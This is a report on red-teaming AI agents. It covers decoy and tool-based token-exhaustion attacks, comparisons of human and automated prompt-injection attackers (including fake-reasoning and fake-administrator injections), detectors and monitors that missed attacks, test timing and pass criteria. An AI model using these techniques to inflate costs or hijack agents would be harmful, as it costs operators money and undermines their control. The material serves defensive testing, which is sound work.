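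An updated version of the study tested coding agents by hiding decoys in the files they worked with. All the agents' programs still passed their unit tests. The worst affected agent, OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, used up to 12.7 times as many reasoning tokens as it did without decoys. Kumar and colleagues consider Claude Code more robust because decoys in two of the three kinds of file barely increased its reasoning. But its output tokens more than doubled with those two kinds and rose from 2,495 to 10,545 with the third, because the agents were writing extra files to solve the decoys. A tester who counted only reasoning tokens would have missed much of the increase in token use.

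The study also concludes that newer models are more vulnerable, but its results are mixed. Under attack, GPT-5 used more reasoning tokens than the older o3-mini on the questions about current facts (3,610 against 2,180) but fewer on the easy questions (2,940 against 4,900).

Three commercial or open-source injection detectors missed the attack. Using a second model to remove irrelevant text from the document worked against decoys written to fit their surroundings, but it also removed material the first model needed, and accuracy fell by about half. Another suggested defense is to set the reasoning limit based only on the user's question. For the purchasing agent, this would mean setting the limit before the agent reads any quotes, so that a supplier can't influence the limit.

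Models can overthink without an attacker. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models kept repeating the same reasoning when a question lacked a necessary fact. A quote with no delivery date might have this effect on the purchasing agent, even if the supplier left the date out by mistake.

### Tools that keep the agent busy

A single model response has a maximum length, which limits the damage from a decoy. An attacker who controls a tool can get around this limit by making the agent call the tool repeatedly.

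In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) raised the cost of running agents by altering tools that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside software. The altered tools returned the correct result only after the agent had made several calls and written out a long list in each. A search program adjusted the wording of the tools' descriptions and messages to make the agents write more.

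Across six models and two sets of tasks, average output rose to between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per task. Mistral Large had the largest increase, from 87 tokens to 57,255, or 658 times as many. At $10 per million tokens, that would raise the cost of 10,000 tasks from about $9 to about $5,700. The attack also roughly halved the speed at which the same computers handled other users' requests.

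Most answers stayed correct. Llama 3.3 70B completed 98.1% of one set of tasks with unaltered tools. With the altered tools, it both produced the long output and completed the task in 96.2% of cases. Monitors that looked for unsafe behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, since making a long list for a tool isn't obviously harmful. The experiments used a simulated agent and tasks that needed only one tool, so the increases could be quite different in a real purchasing system.

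A tool can raise the cost of running an agent even when it works correctly. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that software companies provide to subscribers, where a customer can propose an extra tool. The attacker adds a tool that truthfully reports whether a background process has finished, then asks the agent to do a job and confirm that the process is complete. If other activity keeps adding updates, the process never finishes and the agent keeps checking.

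The researchers compared three conditions: the original task, the task with the extra tool and request when the process had already finished, and the same task with updates still arriving. In one comparison, an agent running Qwen3.8-27B made five calls when the process had finished and 40 when it hadn't. It never used the extra tool with the original request, so the problem came from combining the tool and the request, and reviewing each separately would probably miss it. Four scanners and a model-based review flagged none of the 22 tools they checked.

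The size of the increase depends on the turn limit as well as the agent. Qwen made 40 calls with a limit of 40 turns and 200 with a limit of 200, so it might have made even more with a higher limit. Claude Sonnet 5 went from five calls to 26 in the second test and stopped before reaching the limit. The tasks were selected and the updates simulated, so neither result shows how often this would happen in normal use.

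On a busy day, an honest employee could cause the same problem by asking the purchasing agent to place an order and confirm that the stock records are up to date. The agent should report that the update is still pending and stop. If it doesn't, the company has a fault to fix, whether or not anyone intended harm.

### What the red-team agent should record

Here is an invented log for the purchasing agent, using the prices from the worked bill and an expensive model that costs five times as much per token:

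| Test | Order | Calls to cheap / expensive model | Output tokens | Cost | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest quotes | Correct | 5 / 0 | 500 | $0.129 | Agent finished |
| Rerouting text in a quote | Correct | 0 / 5 | 500 | $0.485 | Agent finished |
| Decoy problem in a quote | Correct | 5 / 0 | 7,500 | $0.199 | Agent finished |
| Status that stays pending | Correct | 40 / 0 | 4,000 | $1.382 | Step limit |

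A test that checked only the order would pass all four. The red-team agent therefore needs to record the router's choice for each call, the tokens and tool calls used, and whether the agent finished or a budget or step limit stopped it.

The main figure should be the cost per completed task, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that completed the task. If 20 attacked runs cost $1.382 each but only 15 complete the order, the cost per completed task is $1.84. Averaging over all 20 runs would hide the money spent on the five failures.

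As with wrong orders, the tester needs honest runs of the same task as a baseline. One run isn't enough because costs vary between runs. If the attack adds a request, as in the *OverServe* tests, the tester also needs runs where the agent can satisfy that request immediately. Otherwise the cost of one reasonable status check would count as part of the attack.

### The trouble with hard limits

A limit of ten model calls would reduce the cost of the attacked run in the worked example from $1.382 to $0.278, about twice the normal cost. It would also stop a legitimate purchase that needs 12 calls because a supplier's website keeps timing out. The company would then pay for the ten calls and get no order. In the *APEX* experiments described earlier, almost half of requests failed under a daily spending cap.

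Zhou and colleagues found that token and call limits contained the cost of their attack but often didn't stop it, because the agent used as much of its allowance as it could and still completed the task. An attack that doubles the cost of every purchase can therefore go unnoticed if it stays under the limits.

A shared daily budget limits how much money the company can lose, but it also lets an attacker deny service to other users. If the purchasing agent had $50 a day, it could run 387 normal tasks. At $1.382 each, 37 attacked tasks would exhaust that budget, and nobody else could place an order until the next day.

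Separate budgets for each user or supplier would reduce this problem, although an attacker with several accounts could still evade them. Shafran and colleagues raise the same objection to tracking how often each user's requests reach the expensive model. A limit on repeated calls to one tool is more precise because it can stop endless status checks without restricting long purchases. The company can also change what the agent waits for. When Yu and colleagues' status tool checked only the updates that existed at the first request, the agent finished normally after 22 calls, even though newer updates were still arriving.

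The tester should try any proposed limit on the longest honest tasks as well as on the attacks, and should check what state a forced stop leaves the order in. If a limit that saves a dollar ends the run after the agent has placed the order but before it has recorded the purchase, an employee may place the order again, and the company will have paid £9,100 twice.

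## How automated red teaming compares with manual red teaming

The company could hire people to attack the purchasing agent instead of using a red-team agent. Which works better depends on what the company wants to know. One method may reach more of the listed attack goals while the other finds more new kinds of attack. They may also differ in cost, speed, repeatability, the severity of their findings, and how well they reflect the business. Published comparisons mostly count the attack goals each method reached, and they use prompt injections and jailbreaks rather than attacks on spending rules.

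### The largest comparison and what it counted

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. The data come from Crucible, a free practice site run by Dreadnode, the company behind the red-teaming agent described earlier. In a typical challenge, participants tried to get a language model to reveal a secret string. They could type attacks into a web page or write a program to send them. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones.

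These percentages are calculated over pairs of one participant and one challenge, however many attempts the participant made. Fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded. In one challenge, a program failed 613 times and succeeded on the 614th attempt, which counts as a single success. Only 347 pairs, about 5%, involved any automation, and in 187 of those the participant also worked by hand. Participants succeeded in 63.1% of these mixed pairs and 76.9% of the purely automated ones.

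Participants decided for themselves whether to automate, so the gap may reflect who they were or which challenges they attempted, for example if they automated the easier ones. The choice of challenges explains very little of the gap. Based on the solve rates that Mulla and colleagues give for each challenge, if the manual participants had attempted the challenges in the same proportions as the automated group, their success rate would have been about 48%, almost exactly their actual rate.

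Skill and persistence are more likely explanations. Someone who can write a program to attack a model may also be better at attacking it by hand. The sorting of sessions also favoured automation. The initial rules labelled every session with ten or fewer attempts as manual and every session with more than 1,000 as automated, so a visitor who left after three failed attempts would count as a manual failure.

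It isn't clear how many more attempts the automated group made than the manual group. Mulla and colleagues give averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. But they count 868 automated sessions, which would mean about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the dataset. If the manual average is right, the automated average is closer to 72 attempts per session.

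A fair experiment would randomly assign people to automate or work by hand and give them all the same amount of time. Without one, the safest conclusion is that people who kept going with the help of a program solved more challenges. That still matters to a company because a program can keep trying at little expense. But people were using these programs, so the study can't show how a red-team agent would perform on its own.

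### A contest that people won

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They ran part of the study as a competition with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants attacked agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates tools such as email, Slack and travel booking. They wrote text for the agent to read in a tool's output, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and revised the text if the attack failed. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task.

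The researchers could compare people with an automated search in 29 scenarios. In the search, one language model rewrote promising attacks and another scored them, and the search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%).

This comparison is between a crowd and one run of one program. Up to several hundred people attempted each scenario independently, but the search was never restarted from scratch. Nasr and colleagues say its results varied a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have succeeded in more scenarios. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search. The other two did worse than the search, so a company that hires one tester shouldn't expect the crowd's result.

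The search also had some advantages. When the defence was a filter for malicious text, the search had access to the filter's confidence score, whereas the participants didn't know that a defence might be present. The participants beat every scenario with less information, which makes their result more impressive.

Nasr and colleagues also found that results depend heavily on the type of automation. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, a fixed attack template from the benchmark never succeeded, while the search reached 75% of its goals. A company that replays a fixed library of attacks against its purchasing agent and records no successes has therefore learned very little about what an adaptive attacker, human or automated, could do.

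### A contest that a model won

By July 2026, a model had outperformed people on another set of scenarios, taken from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The co-authors include staff from several AI companies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Zou and colleagues had run a similar competition for agents earlier in 2025.

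In the newer competition, 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. They placed instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material that an agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. A program checked the action and a model judged the reply.

Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%).

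Wallace and colleagues reused these scenarios to compare the human attackers with GPT-5.5 and with GPT-Red, OpenAI's specialised attacker. The target was GPT-5.1. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the target, its average success rate was about the same as the human attackers'. It did better when it could test its attacks on the target first. GPT-Red had the highest success rate, well above the human attackers', although it hadn't been trained on these scenarios.

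The conditions weren't equal, though. GPT-Red's test tool can show the target's full run, the probabilities the target gave to individual tokens, and feedback from judge models. The human red teamers used a web page that showed the agent's response. OpenAI also both built GPT-Red, the winning attacker, and ran the comparison. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it didn't consider.

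The two contests' results are compatible because they measured human success differently. Nasr and colleagues counted a success if anyone in a large group found an attack, while Wallace and colleagues used an average. Open competitions attract many beginners, and Nasr and colleagues warn that averaging over all participants can understate the ability of the experts among them. A trained attacker may therefore beat the average competitor and still miss an attack that one of several hundred competitors would find.

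### When success rates can be compared

Two attack success rates are comparable only if the attackers had the same goals, the same number of attempts and the same access to the target, and if the same judge scored them. Chouldechova and colleagues' example of a method that drew 392 responses while its rival drew one shows what can happen when the number of attempts differs. The comparisons of people and machines all fail at least one of these conditions:

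| Comparison | What counted as a success | Attempts | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | One participant solved one challenge | As many as each participant chose | Same targets, through a web page or a program |
| Nasr and colleagues | Anyone in the group solved the scenario | Many people against one search of up to 800 queries | The search also saw filters' scores |
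| Wallace and colleagues | Average success rate across scenarios | Not matched | GPT-Red also saw token probabilities and judges' feedback |

The number of attempts can change which method looks better. Suppose 10% of a human tester's attempts on the purchasing agent succeed, compared with 2% of a red-team agent's. If the tester has time for 20 attempts, the red-team agent makes 200, and attempts are independent, the tester has an 88% chance of at least one success and the red-team agent has a 98% chance. The company should compare success rates per attempt if each attempt is expensive or likely to get the attacker caught. If attackers can keep trying for free, it should compare how many goals each method reaches within a realistic budget.

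Nasr and colleagues' competition shows how a success rate per attempt can mislead. In one scenario, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, and 23.8% succeeded when PromptGuard, a filter that blocks suspicious text, was in place. The prizes are a more likely explanation for the increase than the filter helping attackers. Each challenge had a $200 award for the shortest successful attack, so someone who found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it. Those extra successes would raise the rate even if the defended agent was no easier to beat.

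A company can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing lists of findings. If a human tester finds four separate ways to make the agent overpay and the red-team agent finds six, with three in common, the company knows of seven weaknesses and can check each one in the order records. The comparison still depends on how much time each attacker had, but no longer on how many failed or duplicate attempts were counted.

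### How instructions change what red teamers find

Two teams with the same target, budget and judge may still get different results if their instructions differ. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to hundreds of words. Some named a specific risk while others left the choice of harm open, and only some gave examples or defined what counted as harmful.

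The researchers then tested how much the wording mattered. They took five sets of instructions written for human red teamers and had a language model adapt each to three types of harm, with each harm described at three levels of detail. This produced 45 versions. The same attacker model used each version to write 100 attacks, refined them with the PAIR method described earlier, and tried them on five targets. After removing faulty responses, the researchers had 20,812 results:

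| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples included / not included | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Harm defined / not defined | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Harm described broadly / in some detail / specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The figures for examples and definitions are less certain than they look. Each of the five original sets of instructions either had examples or didn't, so something else in those texts could explain the difference. The researchers deliberately varied the type of harm and the level of detail, however. Using a statistical model, they estimate that changing the type of harm named in the instructions altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model.

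More detailed instructions sometimes reduced the success rate. On GLM-5.2, a large open model, attacks based on a broad instruction about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, but this fell to 5.3% when the instruction named a particular poison. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming the poison made the target more likely to refuse. That explanation may not apply to a purchasing agent, which has little reason to refuse a conversation about prices. But a detailed instruction can also narrow the search. If the company tells its red-team agent to find ways around the £10,000 approval threshold, the results will probably not include false delivery dates.

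All the attackers in the experiment were language models, so although the original instructions came from exercises with people, the study doesn't show that people would have reacted to the changes in the same way. It does show that whoever writes the instructions for an automated attacker still makes an important choice. Feffer and colleagues call a success rate uninterpretable without the instructions. At a minimum, a company comparing a human team with a red-team agent should give both the same instructions and keep a copy with the results.

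### Which method finds new kinds of attack?

Nasr and colleagues' automated search tried disguises, encodings, several languages and fake system messages, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. They describe this as an impression from looking at the attacks, not the result of a formal test.

One of GPT-Red's attacks inserts text that resembles the target's own reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's plan as something it has already decided. Wallace and colleagues call this attack independently novel at the time of discovery, while noting that other researchers found it too. Participants in the 2025 competition had also used fake reasoning, and it had the highest success rate, 4.3%, of the 27 strategies into which Dziemian and colleagues sorted all the attempts. GPT-Red may well have found the idea without copying anyone. If so, it shows that a machine can rediscover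 one of the best human strategies, which is useful to a tester but isn't evidence that the machine goes beyond human imagination.

The attack on OpenAI's vending machine agent was also familiar. GPT-Red made its message look as if it came from a trusted administrator, an old trick that a human tester would probably try early.

Automated attackers can also become repetitive. In preliminary experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a single target often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many targets encouraged attacks tailored to each target's weaknesses. A company that optimises attacks against a single purchasing agent should expect the same problem. Using a grid of attack categories, like the one described earlier, would reduce it.

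Originality is also uneven among human testers. In the 2025 competition, one person wrote a group of 63 closely related attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. Of the attack groups that Dziemian and colleagues list, the four that worked in the most scenarios came from four people. The competition may have needed hundreds of entrants mainly to find a few people like this. None of these competitions tested Microsoft's suggestion that human testers overlook attacks that wouldn't fool a person.

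### Severity, cost and speed

The competitions provide little evidence about whether people or machines find more serious weaknesses, because the organisers chose the harmful actions in advance. A successful attack on a trivial goal counts as much as one on a serious goal. The researchers also set GPT-Red's goals in the vending machine test. Companies testing spending rules can judge severity better by comparing the excess cost of each finding, along with any broken constraints or missing approvals.

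Prize money understates the cost of human testing in a competition. The $40,000 fund works out at less than $5 per successful attack, but this excludes the cost of building and running the competition and the unpaid work of everyone who won nothing. A company also can't easily invite hundreds of strangers to attack an unreleased purchasing agent that contains its suppliers' prices.

For most companies, the cost of automation will depend on how often they repeat the test. Suppose a human tester charges £600 a day and needs five days, so a manual test costs £3,000. Setting up a red-team agent takes the same tester six days, and each run then requires £100 in model fees and one day of the tester's time to check the results. The first automated test costs £4,300, including setup. By the fourth version of the purchasing agent, the company would have spent £12,000 on manual tests or £6,400 on automated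 ones. These figures are invented, and the comparison assumes that both methods find equally useful weaknesses and that the red-team agent needs no major changes between versions.

Speed is also hard to compare. In Mulla and colleagues' data, the median time to a successful solution was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. The easiest solutions tend to be manual, since someone who solves a challenge in a minute has no reason to write a program for it. The medians therefore don't show that people work faster than programs. The times were also measured from the first attempt, so they leave out any time spent writing a program beforehand.

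Dheekonda and colleagues claim that their red-teaming agent reduces weeks of work to hours. People spend those weeks choosing attacks, writing test code and rebuilding the set-up when the results are disappointing. An agent could plausibly save much of that time, but that wouldn't show that it finds weaknesses faster than an expert who already has the tools ready. A fair test would time the agent and the expert on the same target.

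### Repeating a test

A program can send the same attack to every new version of the purchasing agent. A person can do this too, but may get bored and vary the wording. But repeating an attack doesn't guarantee the same result. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. For the Claude and GPT families, which were among the most robust, at least half worked again. One failed replay is therefore weak evidence that a fix has worked, and the tester should run each stored attack several times.

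A search for attacks may go differently each time, whether it is manual or automated. A human team that tests a second version will remember the first, and new testers will bring different skills. An automated search can also take a different path each time, as the variation in Nasr and colleagues' results shows. The company should therefore run a new search on each version as well as replay the stored attacks.

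Agents need testing with both old and new attacks, because old attacks can show that known weaknesses haven't returned, but a new attacker may still succeed. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 both ways. When it replayed the attacks from the 2025 human competition, the model resisted them all, although the automatic grader wrongly marked one response as a successful attack. In a new exercise based on the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was also low, at under 4%, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

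### Knowledge of the business

People who know a business may recognise failures that a general attacker would overlook. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners building language-model applications such as banking chatbots and call-centre tools. Some described client-specific rules, such as a ban on mentioning competitors' products. They also described unexpected failures that appeared only when colleagues, testers or early users started using the system.

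In the purchasing example, an experienced buyer may know that one supplier often quotes without delivery charges, or that managers tend to approve anything marked urgent on the last day of the month. These facts could be the basis for promising attacks, but they may not appear in any document the red-team agent can read. The buyer could improve the automated test by writing them down for the red-team agent, so the company still needs the buyer's knowledge.

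"Human red teamers" is too broad a category for planning a test, because business knowledge and attacking skill are different things. The buyer may know which lies sound plausible but not how to hide an instruction in a quote, and an outside security expert has the opposite problem. A company might lose very little by replacing its security expert with a red-team agent, but it might test the wrong things if it leaves out the buyer.

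### Can automation replace people?

The argument that it can relies on several premises:

- Automated attackers reach at least as many goals as people do.
- They find the kinds of attack that people would find.
- A program or model can judge the results without human help.
- The red-team agent can work out which outcomes matter to the company.

The evidence that automated attackers reach as many goals as human testers has become much stronger. In 2025, an automated search reached fewer goals than a crowd of human testers but outperformed two of the three people who attempted every scenario. In 2026, an ordinary frontier model matched the human average with one attack, and a specialised model did much better. For prompt injection, it would now be reasonable to expect a good red-team agent to outperform a typical human tester. No similar comparison exists for false delivery claims or split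 orders.

It is less certain whether automated and manual red teaming find the same kinds of attack. GPT-Red's use of fake reasoning is a promising sign, but the competition scenarios fixed the harmful action and the place where the attacker could insert text, which left little room to discover an unexpected way into the system. For example, a red-team agent that can edit only a quote cannot find an attack in which a dishonest supplier phones an employee and gets the false delivery date into the company's own records.

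A program can judge most orders from the records. But Nasr and colleagues had human judges settle appeals when AgentDojo's automatic checks failed, and they checked the successful attacks by hand. A red-team agent working alone would have missed the errors in those automatic checks or counted them as findings.

The evidence is weakest for letting the red-team agent choose the goals, because people decided what would count as harmful in all these experiments. An agent can propose goals from a spending policy, but someone with authority has to settle gaps in the policy, such as what the £10,000 limit covers. Automation may therefore replace much of the manual attacking, but the evidence doesn't support automating the whole test.

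### Is human creativity indispensable?

One argument for human testers is that people beat all 29 of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, while the automated search missed nine. Lee and Kahng also cite researchers who consider human input indispensable because automated attacks lack creativity and coverage. But this justifies hiring human testers only if they find flaws because they are creative, the company can hire people with that creativity, and automated attackers remain unable to match them.

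It is hard to tell whether human attackers succeed because they are creative or because there are many of them. When several hundred people each try separately, one may succeed through luck or an unusual background. The most direct test would be to run the automated search several hundred times and see whether it still missed any scenarios. Some human attacks do look creative. In one of Mulla and colleagues' examples, a participant needed only 12 attempts to get a model to reveal a secret by asking for the answer to a riddle. Yet they report that techniques usually associated with human creativity had a success rate 37.1 percentage points higher when people automated them. Participants chose their own method, which makes this figure unreliable too, but it doesn't support the idea that creative attacks need a human to carry them out.

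A large crowd's success also doesn't show how well the testers an ordinary company can hire would do. In Mulla and colleagues' data, 41.1% of participants never solved a challenge. A company might find one of the few exceptional attackers, or it might pay someone for a week to try ideas that a red-team agent would have tried in an hour.

The claim may also become outdated. GPT-Red beat the human average less than a year after Nasr and colleagues reported that a crowd of people had outperformed a simpler automated search. An expert may still find attacks that GPT-Red misses, but nobody has shown that this will remain true of later models. For now, human creativity is better described as a useful addition. The case for calling human knowledge of what the company wants indispensable is stronger, because someone still has to define what counts as damage, even for a more capable attacker.

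### How to divide the work

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise promising attacks and use programs to try variations. The advice is sensible, but their figures don't prove it, since participants who combined manual and automated work succeeded less often than those who only automated. The participants who combined methods may have switched because they were stuck on a difficult challenge, in which case their lower success rate isn't evidence against combining the two.

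The other evidence is a better reason to divide the work. For the purchasing agent, the buyer and the finance manager should choose the outcomes to test and write down what counts as a success. These outcomes might include overpaying because of a false claim, buying from an unapproved supplier and bypassing a manager's approval. The buyer should also describe the excuses suppliers and employees really use. A security expert can then decide which messages and records an attacker could plausibly change.

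The red-team agent should do most of the repeated work. It can turn the buyer's description of a late-delivery claim into 200 quotes, vary the supplier and the wording, and record every order. It can also start from attacks that people have already found. Dziemian and colleagues collected 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on the strongest ones. A few attacks that beat a strong model may therefore be more useful than many that beat a weak one.

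Human attackers should spend their limited time where the automated search has found nothing, or has found only one kind of attack. They should know what the search tried, but at least one of them should start without knowing, so that its results don't shape everyone's ideas. If a person finds a new weakness, the red-team agent can look for variations. Lee and Kahng built a similar process for improving prompts. A person marks a wrong response and explains the error, and the system generates related cases for the person to label. In a study with 16 participants, this process produced larger and richer test sets than the comparison method, although the participants were refining a model's behaviour rather than attacking an agent.

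The buyer should also help with the human review described earlier. For example, the buyer might notice that in an attack recorded as failed, the agent chose the right supplier but agreed to pay before delivery. The automated check missed this because the price was correct. The buyer can add advance payment to the list of harmful outcomes, and the red-team agent can then test for it across all the suppliers.

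## Testing before user acceptance and deciding what passes

The buyer, the security expert and the red-team agent could attack the purchasing agent at any stage before its release. The argument for finishing the red teaming before UAT has three premises:

- Acceptance testers mostly use a system as its designers intended, so they rarely find attacks.
- Fixing a weakness changes how the agent behaves.
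- A fix made after acceptance therefore undoes part of what the testers accepted.

If these hold, a company that runs UAT before red teaming must either repeat some of that testing or release an agent whose final version nobody has accepted.

### How well the premises hold

Parloa's *Red teaming conversational AI agents* supports the first premise. The company, which sells customer-service agents, argues that functional tests show only that an agent answers correctly when users behave as expected. This is a vendor's opinion, not a measurement, but it fits the purchasing example. Buyers who test only with honest quotes will never find out that a false delivery claim works on the agent, however many orders they place. The premise is weaker for attacks by employees, because a buyer who finds the approval process annoying may well try to get round it during UAT, much as Anthropic's staff tried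 to trick the AI agent running their office shop.

How far the second premise holds depends on the fix. A new model or a new line in the prompt can change any of the agent's decisions. A check in the ordering tool mainly affects the orders it blocks. IMDA describes an even more contained fix by Cyber Sierra, a company whose agent fills in security questionnaires. The agent gave inaccurate answers when its document store held several versions of the same policy, some of them expired. The developers did not change the agent. They organised the documents by version and expiry date so that it would see only current ones. This still changed the agent's answers, but a tester could predict which answers would change.

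The third premise is about how much work has to be repeated. Suppose UAT takes ten buyers two days, or 20 person-days. If red teaming afterwards has an 80% chance of leading to a fix, and a fix means repeating half of UAT, the expected repeat work is 0.8 × 0.5 × 20 = 8 person-days. If red teaming comes first, a change made during UAT means repeating the red teaming, which might take a night of computing and a day of the tester's time. Red teaming should therefore come first mainly because the red-team agent's work is easier to repeat than the buyers' work.

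This advantage shrinks if people do the red teaming, or if the company has to pay a supplier for each repeat. The research firm Forrester's 2025 article *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* puts prices at $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for a full assessment. At those prices, a company should agree on the cost of repeat tests before signing the contract.

### What acceptance testing can still change

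One objection to red teaming before UAT is that UAT changes the agent. Buyers may complain that the purchasing agent rejects suppliers who promise delivery in "about a week", and the developers may loosen the prompt, after which the red-team results apply only to the earlier version.

Something similar happened at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. According to IMDA, GovTech gave its developers two coding agents in October 2025, after extensive tests. It kept the agents away from critical systems and didn't let them connect to MCP servers. During this first phase, it built controls for MCP connections and had those controls red-teamed. It then made the controls easier to use by replacing complicated local set-ups with the coding tools' own sandboxes and a managed gateway. It also let users choose sandboxes in which the agents needed approval less often. These changes may be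 sensible, but they altered the controls that the red team had tested, and the case study doesn't mention a second round of red teaming.

The remedy is to retest after changes. IMDA advises organisations to define triggers for a review, such as a model update, a modified tool or a drop in performance, and to match the review to the risk. It gives a refined prompt as an example of a minor change. That classification is risky for an agent whose spending rules are in its prompt, because deleting one sentence could remove the requirement to compare three quotes. A company should classify a prompt change by the rules it affects rather than by its length.

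Another objection is that realistic data may appear only during UAT. Red teamers who work with tidy, invented quotes won't encounter the expired price lists in real buyers' inboxes. Cyber Sierra's problem with expired policies came from this kind of outdated data. The company can give the red-team agent a masked copy of last year's purchases, but some data won't exist until people start using the system. It should therefore reserve time for a short second round of attacks using data from UAT.

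Users also know loopholes that engineers don't, but red teaming doesn't have to wait for UAT if the buyer has already helped choose the attack goals. The buyer will still think of some loopholes only after seeing the agent work, so the testers need a simple way to report them as new attack goals.

### What guidance and companies say about timing

Published guidance supports red teaming before release but doesn't settle whether it should come before UAT. IMDA's framework, now in version 1.5, recommends testing before deployment and continuously afterwards, but doesn't mention UAT. It recommends testing whole workflows over repeated runs and checking whether the agent completes the task, follows policy (including sending decisions to a human when required), uses the right tools in the right order, and copes with errors and unusual cases. It also recommends testing agents individually and together,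 since a compromised agent can affect the others.

In the City Developments case described earlier, the company identified data leakage as a key risk and made it the test's priority. Knovel compared replies to restricted accounts with replies to authorised accounts, which gave the testers a reference for spotting leaked information. IMDA doesn't say whether the test came before or after users accepted the system.

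Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) has published separate security guidance for public consultation. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) announces this addendum to CSA's 2024 guidelines on security throughout an AI system's lifecycle, but doesn't place red teaming before or after UAT. IMDA refers readers to the addendum for taint tracing, a method of mapping how untrusted data can move through a system. For the purchasing agent, a tester would follow a supplier's quote from the email into the price comparison, the order form and the message asking a manager for approval. A false claim could have an effect at each of these points, so the tester can use the map to list attacks before anyone runs the agent.

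Microsoft's *Establish Red Teaming Requirement for New Agent Deployments* puts the gate between staging, where developers run a near-final version, and production. Developers submit the results of a red-team scan to security reviewers. If the scan finds a weakness above a set severity, the agent can't go live until the developers fix it and repeat the scan. A company could follow this advice and still do all its red teaming after UAT, when a fix is most likely to change something users have already accepted.

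AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* recommends automated scans at every deployment and on a schedule, plus regular exercises led by people. Forrester recommends attacking prototypes too, because even an incomplete system can reveal serious flaws. Neither source mentions UAT, but both treat red teaming as recurring, which is compatible with completing one full round before UAT.

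There is less evidence about what companies do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports on a June conference session with staff from Lloyds Banking Group. Manija Poulatova, the bank's director of security engineering and operations, said that human testing alone can't scale to hundreds of agent projects, so Lloyds is experimenting with automated attack tools. Kirsty Montignani, its head of security data and AI, said that the bank had seen evidence of "agent hijack", in which an attacker takes control of an agent's behaviour. An agent goes live only when all the accountable owners are satisfied that the risks are under control. The article doesn't mention UAT. It also gives no number of attempts or success rate, so readers can't tell how well the automated tools work.

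The order therefore rests on the argument about cost, and no source here compares the two orders in practice.

### How many failed attacks are enough

A pass criterion needs an attack goal, a number of attempts and a number of successes that the company will tolerate. Suppose the red-team agent makes n attempts and none succeed. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is

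(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 attempts, the bound is 0.99%. The approximation 3/n gives 1%. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a test of this size would find at least one success more than 95% of the time.

A rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker who can make 100 attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The last column below shows how much protection a clean result gives against such an attacker:

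| Attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 further attempts, at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |

The company should choose the number of attempts based on how often a real attacker could try. A supplier who sends one quote a month can make 12 attempts a year, while a customer who can open a new chat after each failure might make hundreds in a weekend. The bound also holds only if the judge detects every successful attack. If the judge detects only 90% of them, 300 attempts with no detected successes give a bound of about 1.1%.

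The criterion can allow a successful attack, but the test must then be longer. To keep the bound at 1%, the company needs 299 attempts with no successes, 473 with one or 628 with two. It must choose one of these plans before testing. If it plans 299 attempts, sees one success and then extends the test to 473, the chance of passing an agent with a true rate of 1% rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

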